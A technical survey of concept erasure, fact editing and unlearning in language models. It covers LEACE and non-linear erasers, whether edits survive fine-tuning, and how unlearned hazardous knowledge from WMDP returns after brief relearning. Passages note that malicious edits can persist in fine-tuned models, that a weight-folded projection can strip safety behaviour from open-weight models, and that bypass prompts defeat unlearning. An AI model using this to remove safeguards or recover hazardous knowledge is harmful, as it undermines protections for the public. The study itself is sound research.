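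The rebound may occur because linear guarding applies to the dataset as a whole. *Null It Out* notes that a classifier may still be able to predict gender among nurses alone. LEACE makes the average representation of all women equal to that of all men, but the averages for female and male nurses can still differ.

In the larger test, the researchers removed information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of two families of language models, LLaMA and Pythia. They calculated the projections from the first layer to the last, because changing one layer alters the inputs to the next. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an earlier method that uses an orthogonal projection.

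| Intervention | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Predicting from token frequency alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions did almost no harm, so the models depended on the directions that carry part of speech. SAL did more damage than LEACE in every model, which supports using LEACE's oblique projection. However, LEACE left Pythia 12B worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies. Losing part-of-speech information shouldn't do that much damage by itself, so the later layers were probably also responding badly to unfamiliar inputs, and the experiment probably overstates how much Pythia relies on parts of speech.

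These results date from 2023, and LEACE has since become a common research tool for measuring what information a model uses. *LIBERTy* (2026) measures how much a concept affects a model's predictions by comparing the predictions before and after the concept is erased. Its tests include the model Qwen2.5 1.5B and a task that predicts a disease from symptoms. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses LEACE to erase information about whether something is politically inclined.

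*Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) erased negation, sentiment and logical entailment from each of BERT's 12 layers and measured how much closer together the representations of nearly identical inputs became. At layer 11, erasing negation brought them 9.9% closer, compared with 0.1% for erasing a random direction of matching strength. Erasing sentiment brought them 6.8% closer, and erasing entailment 3.1%. The erasures passed 8 of 11 checks of whether they affected only the intended concept, so even a single projection can have side effects.

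### What a non-linear classifier can still detect

The main objection to linear erasure is that the information may remain in a nonlinear form. Suppose that after erasure, group A lies at −1 and 1 on a line, and group B at −2 and 2. Both groups average zero, so they meet LEACE's condition. But squaring gives 1 for every point in group A and 4 for every point in group B, so a classifier that can use squares separates them perfectly.

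The same example shows a smaller gap in the guarantee. A linear rule that assigns everything above 1.5 to group B gets three of the four points right. This is possible because LEACE's theorem rules out a lower training loss but not better accuracy. Ordinary training minimizes loss, so it would not find this rule.

Non-linear traces of a concept often remain after erasure. After 35 rounds of INLP on the GloVe vectors, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. After R-LACE, non-linear classifiers scored above 90%.

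Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, provide the broadest evidence on recent models. They erased gender, sycophancy and the safety of replies from the middle layers of 13 open language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. After erasure with LEACE, a linear method, a newly trained neural classifier scored on average 18 to 19 points above chance. Results differed greatly between concepts, and linear methods were enough to remove sycophancy.

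Whether these traces matter depends on who or what might use them. If the next step is a linear classifier, linear erasure prevents it from recovering the concept, and *Null It Out* recommends placing the projection just before a network's last layer for this reason. If the concept is erased earlier in a language model, the later layers are non-linear and could in principle recover it. LEACE's developers argue that models seem to encode many features linearly, so removing the linear part may be enough to change behaviour. That argument doesn't apply to privacy, because an outsider trying to recover the concept can use any classifier.

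### Erasing non-linear traces

One extension is to add non-linear features, such as squares and products of the coordinates, and erase the concept from the longer vector. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) did this with kernels, which are functions that compare two vectors as if these features had been calculated. They applied R-LACE to the expanded features, then trained a neural network to produce vectors in the original space with the same information removed.

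Kernel-based erasure worked best when the classifier used the same kernel as the eraser. When both used the same polynomial kernel, the classifier's average accuracy at predicting gender fell from over 99% to 59%. But a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98%, and a small neural network reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used. Removing the features that one classifier relies on therefore does little to stop another from recovering the concept.

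Non-linear erasure also had no advantage on a stereotype test, which measured whether male names were closer than female names to words for scientific fields. The association fell from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 with every kernel, including the linear one. Linear erasure may therefore be enough to reduce a bias even when it can't hide the attribute.

LEOPARD, from Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, makes the groups' whole distributions match, including their spread and shape as well as their averages. If two distributions are identical, no classifier of any kind can tell them apart. LEOPARD looks for an orthogonal projection P = UUᵀ that keeps r dimensions, and minimises

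γ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD²(group 1, group 2).

The first term keeps P close to a true projection. The second, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how much the two groups' distributions differ after projection. With the kernel Saillenfest and Lemberger chose, its exact value is zero only if the distributions are the same. The version that worked best first applies an orthogonal form of LEACE.

In a test on the BERT biographies, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions reduced a neural classifier's accuracy on gender from 99.4% to 55.9%, close to the 53.5% expected from guessing. Accuracy on professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, whereas LEACE lowered it by two points. Keeping only 50 dimensions reduced both accuracies to 54.1%.

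Part of this loss comes from using a projection. If a concept shows up only as a difference in spread, as with the points at ±1 and ±2, a projection can hide it only by removing the whole direction, along with anything else that direction represents.

### Moving each representation separately

MANCE moves each representation separately instead of removing whole directions. It trains a small neural network to detect the concept and calculates which change to a representation would most affect the network's prediction. It then finds similar representations from ordinary text, projects the change onto the main directions in which they vary, and moves the representation a small step along the result. Every eight rounds, it trains a new network to detect whatever remains of the concept.

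MANCE uses projection to confine changes in representations to directions that ordinary text uses, so that the changed representations still resemble those the rest of the model normally processes. AlphaEdit uses projection in almost the opposite way, restricting its edits to directions that existing keys hardly use.

The strongest version, MANCE++, starts with LEACE and another linear projection that reduces differences in spread. Avitan and colleagues allowed each method to lower accuracy on a related task, such as predicting professions when the erased concept was gender, by at most 3 points. MANCE++ met this limit in 37 of 39 combinations of model and concept, and in 32 of them the neural classifier's accuracy was within half a point of guessing. Obliviator, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, achieved this in 13. A version without the projection onto normal directions met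 the limit in 30 combinations and left the classifier about 10 points above guessing on average.

Two features of the test favour MANCE++. The researchers chose the best stopping point for each step-by-step method using the same test scores they report. The final classifier was a small neural network, the same kind that MANCE trains against. Tests with other kinds of classifier would be more convincing, given how poorly protection carried over between classifiers in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. Avitan and colleagues describe the scores as measurements, not guarantees.

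### Can non-linear erasure have a guarantee?

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, offer a guarantee under ideal conditions. Their method trains two networks. An encoder turns a representation x into an erased version e(x), and a decoder tries to rebuild x from e(x) and the concept label c. The loss is

‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c),

averaged over the data in the first term. HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence that is zero only when two quantities are independent, given a suitable kernel. The decoder receives the label separately, so the encoder can leave the concept out without making reconstruction harder.

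If reconstruction is perfect and the representation e(x) is fully independent of the concept, then provably no classifier can recover the concept from e(x), and no other representation independent of the concept could keep more information about x. However, training on a finite dataset can only approximate these conditions. The theory also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the concept, which is rarely true. For example, if most nurses in a dataset are women, a representation that reveals who is a nurse also reveals something about gender.

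In practice, the method still performs better than earlier ones. On BERT, with gender accuracy at about 56%, it kept profession accuracy at about 74%, while Obliviator kept it at 56% to 61%. On DeepSeek 7B, profession accuracy was 76.3% and gender accuracy was about 57%. Both were higher on LLaMA-3.2 1B, at about 81% and 63%.

The decoder can also replace a concept instead of removing it if it receives a different label. Simai and colleagues used this to shift Qwen2.5 7B's output from toxic to non-toxic text. The average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, while perplexity rose from 3.44 to 3.81.

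LEACE's developers doubt that anyone can hide a concept from all non-linear classifiers without seriously damaging the representation, unless they know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the concept in encrypted form. No practical classifier would detect it, so a classifier's failure to find a concept does not prove that the concept has been erased.

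### Folding a projection into the weights

An eraser that runs as a separate step has the same weakness as UUE's adapter, because anyone with the model's files could delete it. If the eraser is linear, the developer can build it into the weights instead. Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, and P is the projection to apply to its output. Since P(Wx) = (PW)x, the developer can replace the weights with

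W′ = PW.

For example, let W have the columns (2, 1), (0, 3) and (1, 4), and let P be the LEACE projection from the four-point example, which copies the first coordinate into the second. The columns of PW are then (2, 2), (0, 0) and (1, 1). For the input (1, 0, 1), the original layer gives (3, 5), which P turns into (3, 3). The new layer, with weights PW, gives (3, 3) directly, so it needs no extra computation. If the original layer also adds a constant c and the eraser adds b, the new layer's constant is Pc + b.

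As in ZeroUnlearn, the projection multiplies the weight matrix on the left, so it limits what the layer can output. Other layers can still add the concept to the hidden representation, so changing one matrix may not erase it from the model.

The *LEACE* experiments applied the projection to the input of each block. A developer can fold this projection into the matrix V that multiplies the input, because V(Px + b) = (VP)x + Vb. This works for INLP, R-LACE, LEACE and LEOPARD, which are all linear. MANCE and the encoder of Simai and colleagues have no single matrix to fold in, so they must remain separate steps.

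Folding the projection that erases a concept into the model's weights leaves no separate component that someone could delete to undo the erasure, although later training might restore an erased direction. The same operation can also remove safety behaviour from models whose weights anyone can download.

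## Do edited facts survive later fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning usually removes some of a model's edits, even when the training data is unrelated to them. The share lost ranges from almost none to almost all, depending on the model, the editing method and the kind of fine-tuning. This matters to people who have corrected a model's facts and want the corrections to last when others adapt the model, and also to people who suspect that a downloaded model contains malicious edits and want fine-tuning to remove them.

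In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues tested more than 200 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method. They used three editing methods: MEMIT; AlphaEdit, which confines edits to directions that existing keys hardly use; and MEND, which trains a separate network to turn a fine-tuning gradient into an edit. They wrote 100, 1,000 or 10,000 facts into a model and then fine-tuned it, mostly on 170,000 questions about common sense and science. They compared full fine-tuning, rank-8 LoRA, and DoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the length and direction of weight vectors separately.

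### How many edits remain

These are the success rates for 1,000 zsRE edits:

| Model | Editor | Unedited | Edited | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 32.8% | 77.9% | 43.5% | 45.2% | 81.2% |
| | AlphaEdit | 32.8% | 93.1% | 54.5% | 55.1% | 24.7% |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 23.5% | 99.1% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 98.7% |
| | AlphaEdit | 23.5% | 99.3% | 84.7% | 81.7% | 99.0% |
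| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 45.6% | 51.4% | 46.5% | 46.0% | 10.2% |
| | AlphaEdit | 45.6% | 93.2% | 50.5% | 51.5% | 24.4% |

AlphaEdit raised Llama 2's score from 45.6% to 93.2%, but LoRA fine-tuning then lowered it to 50.5%. Llama 2 scored 46.9% after the same training without edits, so only about 3.5 of the 47.6 points AlphaEdit had added were left.

MEMIT's edits seem more durable on Llama 2, but they had added only 5.8 points before fine-tuning. CounterFact allows a fairer comparison because both editors started close to 100%. After 1,000 edits and DoRA fine-tuning, MEMIT's success rate was 94.5% and AlphaEdit's was 56.9%. At MEMIT's rate, most malicious edits could also persist in models fine-tuned from the edited one.

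Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit's edits are more fragile than MEMIT's in all three models. The evidence is strong for Llama 2 but mixed for the other two. On GPT-2 XL, LoRA lowered AlphaEdit's CounterFact success from 100% to 89.3% and MEMIT's from 93.4% to 78.4%, so AlphaEdit held up slightly better. On GPT-J, the two editors were about equal after 1,000 zsRE edits. After 10,000 edits, AlphaEdit did worse, falling from 89.8% to 50.0% while MEMIT fell from about 97% to 66.5%.

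Fine-tuning reduced GPT-J's average success rate on the zsRE tests by roughly a sixth, and those of the other two models by about two-fifths. GPT-J and Llama 2 are close in size, with 6 and 7 billion weights, so size does not explain the difference.

Small differences in these results are not very reliable. The paper reports that DoRA removes slightly more than LoRA (29.9% compared with 28.7%), but those averages come from a summary in which the DoRA and LoRA labels are swapped relative to the full results. In two of the tests with 100 AlphaEdit edits, all three editing scores are identical before and after DoRA, which suggests a copying error.

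Editing also made later fine-tuning less effective. In 122 of 144 cases, the edited model did worse on the new tasks than an unedited model with the same training. The largest drop, from 79.9% to 36.1%, came after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2. That training run probably failed, because the same set-up with 10,000 edits reached about 78%.

Edits to image generators can fade too. He, Liu and colleagues (*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, 2025) edited Stable Diffusion to reduce gender stereotypes about professions. The edit lowered the bias score for pictures of a CEO from 0.88 to 0.50, and full fine-tuning on 1,220 anime-style pictures then raised it to 0.70. DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures, left the score at 0.49.

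### The edit flip ratio

A success rate can hide some of the changes, because fine-tuning may break some edits while making others work that had failed. Full fine-tuning even raised MEMIT's success on GPT-2 XL from 77.9% to 81.2%. Cheng and colleagues therefore also report the edit flip ratio, which counts only edits that worked before fine-tuning:

EFR = P(edit fails after fine-tuning | edit worked before).

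Suppose 80 of 100 edits work at first. After fine-tuning, 64 of those 80 still work, and 8 of the 20 that failed now work. The success rate falls by 8 points, from 80% to 72%, but the flip ratio is 16/80, or 20%.

On GPT-J with 10,000 zsRE edits, LoRA flipped 15.6% of MEMIT's successful edits and 25.3% of AlphaEdit's. Full fine-tuning flipped 3.6% of MEMIT's.

These flip ratios are hard to reconcile with the success rates. With 1,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, LoRA lowered the success rate by 14.6 points, but the flip ratio was only 5.5%. If both measures counted success the same way, the drop could not exceed the flip ratio, because every lost success is a flip. The likely reason is that the zsRE score includes credit for partly correct answers. GPT-J scored 99.07% on 100 facts, which would be impossible if each answer counted only as right or wrong. The flip ratios are therefore better for comparing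 methods than for counting lost facts.

A model that loses an edit during fine-tuning does not necessarily return to its old answer. One CounterFact edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered "London". In a handful of examples that the researchers read by hand, edits to common words, such as "English" or "piano", tended to last longer than edits to rare ones, such as "Lecanorales", an order of fungi.

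### Edited facts and original facts

Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, compared edited facts with facts a model had learned in its original training. They chose 50 facts to edit and 100 to leave alone, and the model knew all of them confidently at the start. Most editing methods changed one fact at a time, while MEMIT changed ten at once.

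They then fine-tuned the edited models on web pages, true statements, film reviews or instructions with answers. To keep the training data from contradicting an edit, they removed every text that shared a significant word with the tested facts. They also trained each model until it reached the same score on the new task, so an edit could not survive just because its model had learned less.

After instruction training, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 gave these results:

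| Editor | Edited facts kept | Original facts kept |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37.4% | 82.4% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 63.4% | 83.1% |
| MALMEN | 81.5% | 81.7% |

MALMEN is a successor to MEND that can combine many edits. After fine-tuning, the model retained about the same share of MALMEN's edits as of its original facts, but the losses happened at different stages. All the edits worked at first, and 18.5% of them were lost during fine-tuning. The share of original facts retained had already fallen from 100% to about 80% when the model was edited, and fine-tuning hardly reduced it further.

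The kind of training data also mattered. On GPT-2 XL, edits made with ROME and MEMIT survived least often after training on web pages, film reviews or instructions, but ROME's edits survived most often after training on short factual statements. Those statements had the same form as the edits, so Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME's edits depend on that form.

They also tracked the model's answers during training. After the ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2% as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. After less than half a pass through the web pages, this had fallen to 29.7%. After two passes, the most likely answer was "Intel" at 24.7%, and neither "Apple" nor the correct answer, "Microsoft", was in the top three. As with Laurent Cars, fine-tuning removed the edit without restoring the original fact.

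### Does it help to leave the edited layers alone?

If an edit changes only a few layers, a developer might protect it by freezing those layers and fine-tuning the rest. The two studies reach opposite conclusions about whether this works.

Wen and Zhang found that limiting which layers are fine-tuned helps preserve edits. They edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, then fine-tuned only the layers after layer 10, 20, 30 or 40. Later cut-offs preserved more edits, and with the cut-off at 40, edited facts lasted as well as original ones. In another test, they edited layer 10 and fine-tuned a window of five layers. Edits were preserved least well when the window was centred on layer 10.

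Cheng and colleagues found that leaving the edited layers out of fine-tuning did not help the edits survive. They edited layers 4 to 8 of Llama 2 with AlphaEdit and then trained only the other layers with DoRA. They report that 96% of 100 edits worked before this training and 72% afterwards, while 98% worked after training every layer.

However, the 96% and 98% appear to be results for GPT-2 XL, not Llama 2. They match the paper's full results for GPT-2 XL after LoRA and after DoRA, as do the scores for paraphrases and neighbouring facts. The following table replaces them with the Llama 2 figures from the same full results.

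| Layers trained | 100 edits, as reported | 100 edits, Llama 2 figures | 1,000 edits, as reported | 1,000 edits, Llama 2 figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| All | 98% | 61% | 90.6% | 56.9% |
| Only the edited layers | 66% | 66% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| All except the edited layers | 72% | 72% | 60.3% | 60.3% |

With these figures, freezing the edited layers saved 11 edits in the test of 100 and kept the success rate about 3 points higher after 1,000 edits. More than a quarter of the edits in the smaller test still failed, so changes to other layers are enough to undo an edit. Training only the edited layers no longer looks like an especially good way to remove edits, since training every layer removed slightly more.

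A test on GPT-J, where the comparison figures come from the same model, showed no benefit from freezing the edited layers. After 100 MEMIT edits, the edit success rate was 99.1%. Training every layer with DoRA reduced it to 89.9%, and training all except the edited layers reduced it to 86.4%.

The designs of the two studies explain much of the remaining disagreement:

| | Cheng and colleagues, Llama 2 test | Wen and Zhang |
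|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 7B, 32 layers | GPT-2 XL, 48 layers |
| Edits | 100 or 1,000 together | One at a time |
| Editor | AlphaEdit | ROME or fine-tuning one layer |
| Edited layers | 4 to 8 | 1 or 10 |
| Layers trained | All the others, including those before the edit | Only those after a cut-off, or a window of five |
| Length of training | A set number of passes | Until a set score on the new task |

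Wen and Zhang froze far more than the edited layer. In the cut-off test, nothing before the edit could change, so the edited layer kept receiving the same key. With the cut-off at 40, most of the later layers stayed the same too. In the Llama 2 test, almost everything around the edit could change. Freezing most of a network can therefore protect an edit even if freezing only the edited layers does little. However, it leaves the model less room to learn, and Wen and Zhang needed more passes through the data to reach the same score.

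### Can fine-tuning write in the null space?

Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they lie in the null space. They argue that fine-tuning concentrates on the directions that most affect the loss, so edits in the null space are unstable and can shrink or rotate. But edits stored in directions that training rarely changes should stay in place. We can check this more carefully using the mathematics of a linear layer.

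Suppose a layer computes y = Wx, and let e be the gradient of the loss with respect to y, which acts as an error signal. One step of plain gradient descent changes the weights by

ΔW = −η Σ exᵀ,

where η is the learning rate and the sum runs over the fine-tuning inputs. If u is a direction in which every input is zero, then xᵀu = 0 for each of them, and ΔWu = 0. Plain full fine-tuning cannot write in a direction that its inputs do not use. If those inputs resemble the keys that AlphaEdit protects, they hardly use the directions that hold its edits, and the edits should stay almost untouched.

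LoRA behaves differently. In its correction BA, B starts at zero and A at random values, so the first step changes only B, and the layer's weights change by

ΔW = −η Σ exᵀAᵀA.

Because of the factor AᵀA, LoRA also changes W along directions the input doesn't use. For example, suppose the input is (1, 0, 0) and AlphaEdit has stored an edit in the third column of W. Plain gradient descent changes only the first column. If A is the single row (1, 1, 2), xᵀAᵀA is (1, 1, 2), so LoRA also changes the second column, and changes the third by twice as much as the first. Another random A could change the third column in the opposite direction. For a single input and a rank of 8, the change along a typical unused direction is about 1/√8, or 35%, of the change along the input's own direction.

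LoRA can write in the null space from its first step if the developer applies it to the edited matrix. In practice, full fine-tuning can too.

One is the optimiser, which in both studies was AdamW. AdamW rescales each entry of the gradient separately. For the input (2, 1), the direction (1, −2) is free, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0. Plain gradient descent changes the two columns in the ratio 2 to 1, so it doesn't change the weights along that direction. The first AdamW step changes both columns by about the same amount, and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = −1, so it does change the weights along that direction. AdamW also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step, but this effect is too small to matter. At the settings Wen and Zhang used for web pages, 10,000 steps would shrink an edit by about 0.5%.

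The other reason is that the null space is only approximate, as Liu and colleagues showed in their work on BetaEdit, so fine-tuning inputs may use directions that AlphaEdit treats as free. The fine-tuning data may also differ from the Wikipedia text used to compute the preserved keys. *Moir* (2026) argues that Wikipedia samples miss other domains and the changes that instruction training makes to a model's internal vectors. After 20,000 edits, the tested models scored 79.9% on school maths problems when the preserved keys came from text the model itself had generated, but 10.9% when the keys came from Wikipedia. This result concerns damage from editing, but it suggests that maths problems use directions that look free in Wikipedia text, so fine-tuning on such problems could overwrite edits stored there.

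### Losing an edit without overwriting it

Overwriting cannot easily explain why AlphaEdit's edits would be more fragile than MEMIT's. Fine-tuning adds its own change, ΔW, to the edited weights. If the key k for an edited subject stays the same, the layer's output for that subject moves by ΔWk, whichever editor wrote the fact. In the three-column example, even plain gradient descent disturbs an edited subject with the key (1, 0, 1), because that key shares the first direction with the fine-tuning input.

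The choice of editor matters more if the key changes, as it can when fine-tuning alters earlier layers. Suppose a key has length 1 but a component of only 0.2 in the free directions. AlphaEdit has to produce the whole edit through that component, so if fine-tuning reduces it to 0.1, the edit loses half its strength (assuming a very small λ). An edit that used the whole key would lose only 2%. MEMIT should fall in between, since it favours little-used directions but is not confined to them.

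Fine-tuning can also break an edit by changing later layers. The edit's target output vector suits those layers as they were at the time of the edit, so the same vector may lead to a different answer once they change. The cut-off test supports this explanation. Every cut-off left the edited layer and its key unchanged, but more edits survived when fewer later layers could change.

### How the explanations fit the results

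Reasoning from plain gradient descent suggests that edits should survive full fine-tuning better than LoRA, and on GPT-J they did. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, the edit success rate was 74.6% with full fine-tuning and 50.0% with LoRA. MEMIT shows a similar gap, as expected if the disturbance from fine-tuning does not depend on the editing method. But the edits may have survived full fine-tuning better because it changed GPT-J less. The unedited model reached only 37.4% on the new tasks with full fine-tuning, compared with 64.2% with LoRA.

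Llama 2 shows the opposite pattern, but full fine-tuning seems to have damaged the whole model, so this result is weak evidence about where fine-tuning makes its changes. When the model was fine-tuned after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, its zsRE score fell to 24.4%, far below the 45.6% it had before editing. On CounterFact, success fell to 48.6% and specificity to 52.1%, both close to the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

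The GPT-2 XL results are the hardest to explain by overwriting, because full fine-tuning preserved MEMIT's edits but removed AlphaEdit's. A shift in the keys could cause that difference, but so could a mistake in the experiment. After 100 AlphaEdit edits and full fine-tuning, all three zsRE scores match, to two decimal places, those of a model fine-tuned the same way without edits.

The LoRA and DoRA results give some support to the idea that fine-tuning shifts keys. An edit that depends on a small part of the key should also work less well on paraphrases, because different wording changes the key slightly. On Llama 2, after 1,000 edits and before any fine-tuning, AlphaEdit's edits worked on 67.8% of CounterFact paraphrases and MEMIT's on 94.5%. AlphaEdit then lost far more edits during fine-tuning. On GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit did better on paraphrases, with 95.8% to MEMIT's 81.4%, and its edits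 also survived LoRA better. Two models are too few to establish a link between working on paraphrases and surviving fine-tuning, but comparing the subjects' keys before and after fine-tuning would directly test whether they shift.

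## Does removed knowledge come back after later fine-tuning?

Removed knowledge often comes back after later fine-tuning, sometimes even when the new training data doesn't contain it. Most of the evidence concerns gradient ascent and other training-based unlearning methods. The main relearning studies do not cover task-vector subtraction or null-space constraints.

What a return means depends on the data. Suppose a model has unlearned where a novelist was born, and someone then fine-tunes it on one of three kinds of text:

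- The removed data, such as the novelist's biography. If the model names the birthplace again, the biography may simply have taught it a second time.
- Related data, such as other details about the novelist or the birthplaces of other novelists. These texts don't state the answer, but they may make it easier to guess.
- Unrelated data, such as chemistry questions. These can't teach the birthplace, so if the model names it again, the weights probably held it all along.

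### Fine-tuning on the removed data

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, compared 12 unlearning methods on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge. They then briefly fine-tuned 11 of the unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 50 documents from the forget set.

One of the methods was RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which the developers of WMDP proposed. It trains the model to minimise

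‖h_f − cu‖² + α‖h_r − h_r⁰‖².

Here h_f is the hidden representation of a forget text at a chosen layer, u is a random direction that stays fixed during training, and c sets how far to push h_f along u. Later layers therefore receive noise when the input concerns the forgotten topic. The second term keeps h_r, the representation of a retain text, close to its original value, h_r⁰. Neither term depends on whether the weights still store the facts.

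The choice of direction matters little for forgetting. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested a close variant of RMU on Zephyr. A random direction lowered the model's WMDP score from 54.4% to 25.6%, and a direction that represents truthfulness lowered it to 28.2%. This fits the idea that the method obscures the useful signal instead of deleting what produces it.

The table shows accuracy before and after the relearning step for some of the TRIAGE models. The general score covers MMLU topics outside biology and computer security. Random guessing would score 25% on every measure.

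| Method | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cyber | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.8% | 44.2% | 65.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% → 69.4% | 25.9% → 44.1% | 64.7% → 64.6% |
| NPO | 52.9% → 69.4% | 27.6% → 42.9% | 62.9% → 64.7% |
| DPO | 64.1% → 69.8% | 39.3% → 45.3% | 64.1% → 65.7% |
| Obliviate | 70.0% → 70.7% | 43.3% → 43.7% | 65.9% → 66.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7% → 24.7% | 26.6% → 26.6% | 26.8% → 28.7% |
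| Gradient difference | 24.7% → 27.2% | 26.6% → 24.4% | 24.0% → 25.7% |

Relearning from fifty documents restored 36.5 of the 36.9 points of biology accuracy that RMU had removed. That few documents could hardly teach the answers to most of the 1,273 biology questions, so most of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

Gradient ascent looks the most resistant to relearning only because it had badly damaged the model. The model's general score was already close to guessing, so there was little left for fine-tuning to reactivate. Obliviate gained almost nothing because it had not made the model forget in the first place. A small gain after relearning is therefore evidence of lasting removal only if the model had clearly forgotten the material and still worked otherwise.

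Removed knowledge may return even after a model's accuracy falls to chance. Gradient ascent also reduced Zephyr to guessing on both hazardous topics, but the same relearning step restored about 55% of the lost accuracy. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, most of the methods barely lowered the scores, so the experiment provides little evidence about relearning in larger models.

Ataee and Triantafillou also looked inside the models for signs that removed knowledge would return. They measured how much unlearning had changed how sensitive the loss on the forget texts was to each weight. Among the eight models that had not collapsed, larger changes were correlated with larger recoveries (a correlation of 0.76). But each model that had forgotten something regained roughly what it had lost, so the correlation may only mean that models that forgot more had more to regain.

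*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) shows that a model's resistance to prompts after unlearning can differ greatly from its resistance to later fine-tuning. The method trains LoRA matrices to make the model uncertain about each token of the forget set, and repairs the retained knowledge between steps. On the TOFU benchmark with the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, two standard prompts for bypassing the unlearning worked on less than 3% of the questions after BLADE, compared with 11% to 26% after RMU.

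One pass of fine-tuning over the forget set undid much of the forgetting. BLADE's overall score, which combines forgetting with model utility, fell by 69% on average across two model sizes and three forget-set sizes. The score of PDU, its strongest competitor, fell by 61%. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues suspect that BLADE moves the weights only just far enough to make the forgotten text unlikely.

These falls are harder to interpret than the TRIAGE results because the training and the test used the same questions and answers. Even a model that had never been trained on information about the authors would have learned something about them. Giving such a model the same training would show how much of the fall was reteaching. The relearning tests also used a single random seed.

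### Retraining on some facts to test others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that largely avoids this problem. They start with facts a model knows but could not infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. After unlearning all of them, they split the facts into two groups, T and V, fine-tune the model on T, and test it on V.

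Training on T can't teach the model the facts in V. But if unlearning only stopped the model from giving this kind of answer, training on T may also bring back its answers to V. Any facts in V that return must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

Their definition of deletion is strict. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Imagine that it had been founded in 1949 instead, and that a model had learned that date and then unlearned it. If unlearning really removes the date, the final weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols,

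I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. High accuracy on V means that I is above zero. Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because a different attack might still find the facts.

Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. Three datasets contained facts from pre-training: the years of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In each run, the model retrained on 628 questions and answered 157 others. Deeb and Roger tried RMU, gradient difference, and training on texts that state each question's wrong answers, at settings that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained knowledge. They measured the result as

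recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining.

The recovery rate was above 88% for all three methods on all three datasets. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing among four options scores 25%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%, and the unlearned model would have regained about 79% of the original's lead over guessing.

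Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU on the event years until accuracy on retained knowledge fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the forgotten years. Limiting unlearning to protect other knowledge therefore does not explain why the facts stayed in the weights.

Researchers also checked whether retraining a model on some forgotten facts could reveal others that they knew were still hidden in it. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half. Unlearning therefore left intact whatever the first half had learned about the birthdays. Accuracy on the forgotten birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on some of them quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%.

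The test could miss remaining knowledge if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, because fine-tuning on T might then not uncover V. It also needs independent facts, so it can't easily measure whether a model has lost a skill such as programming.

### Facts learned in fine-tuning may be easier to delete

The results differed on a fourth dataset, which paired random names with random birth years that the model first learned through fine-tuning. After unlearning with gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. If the original model scored 100%, guessing would give a rate of 25%, so little of the knowledge seems to have survived. Recovery was still high after unlearning with RMU.

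The researchers reached this conclusion for this dataset after correcting an error in it. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, a post that accompanied the study, Roger (2024) explains that the first version of the dataset gave some names two different birthdays. With that version, the facts had seemed recoverable. A reviewer's comments led the researchers to the mistake.

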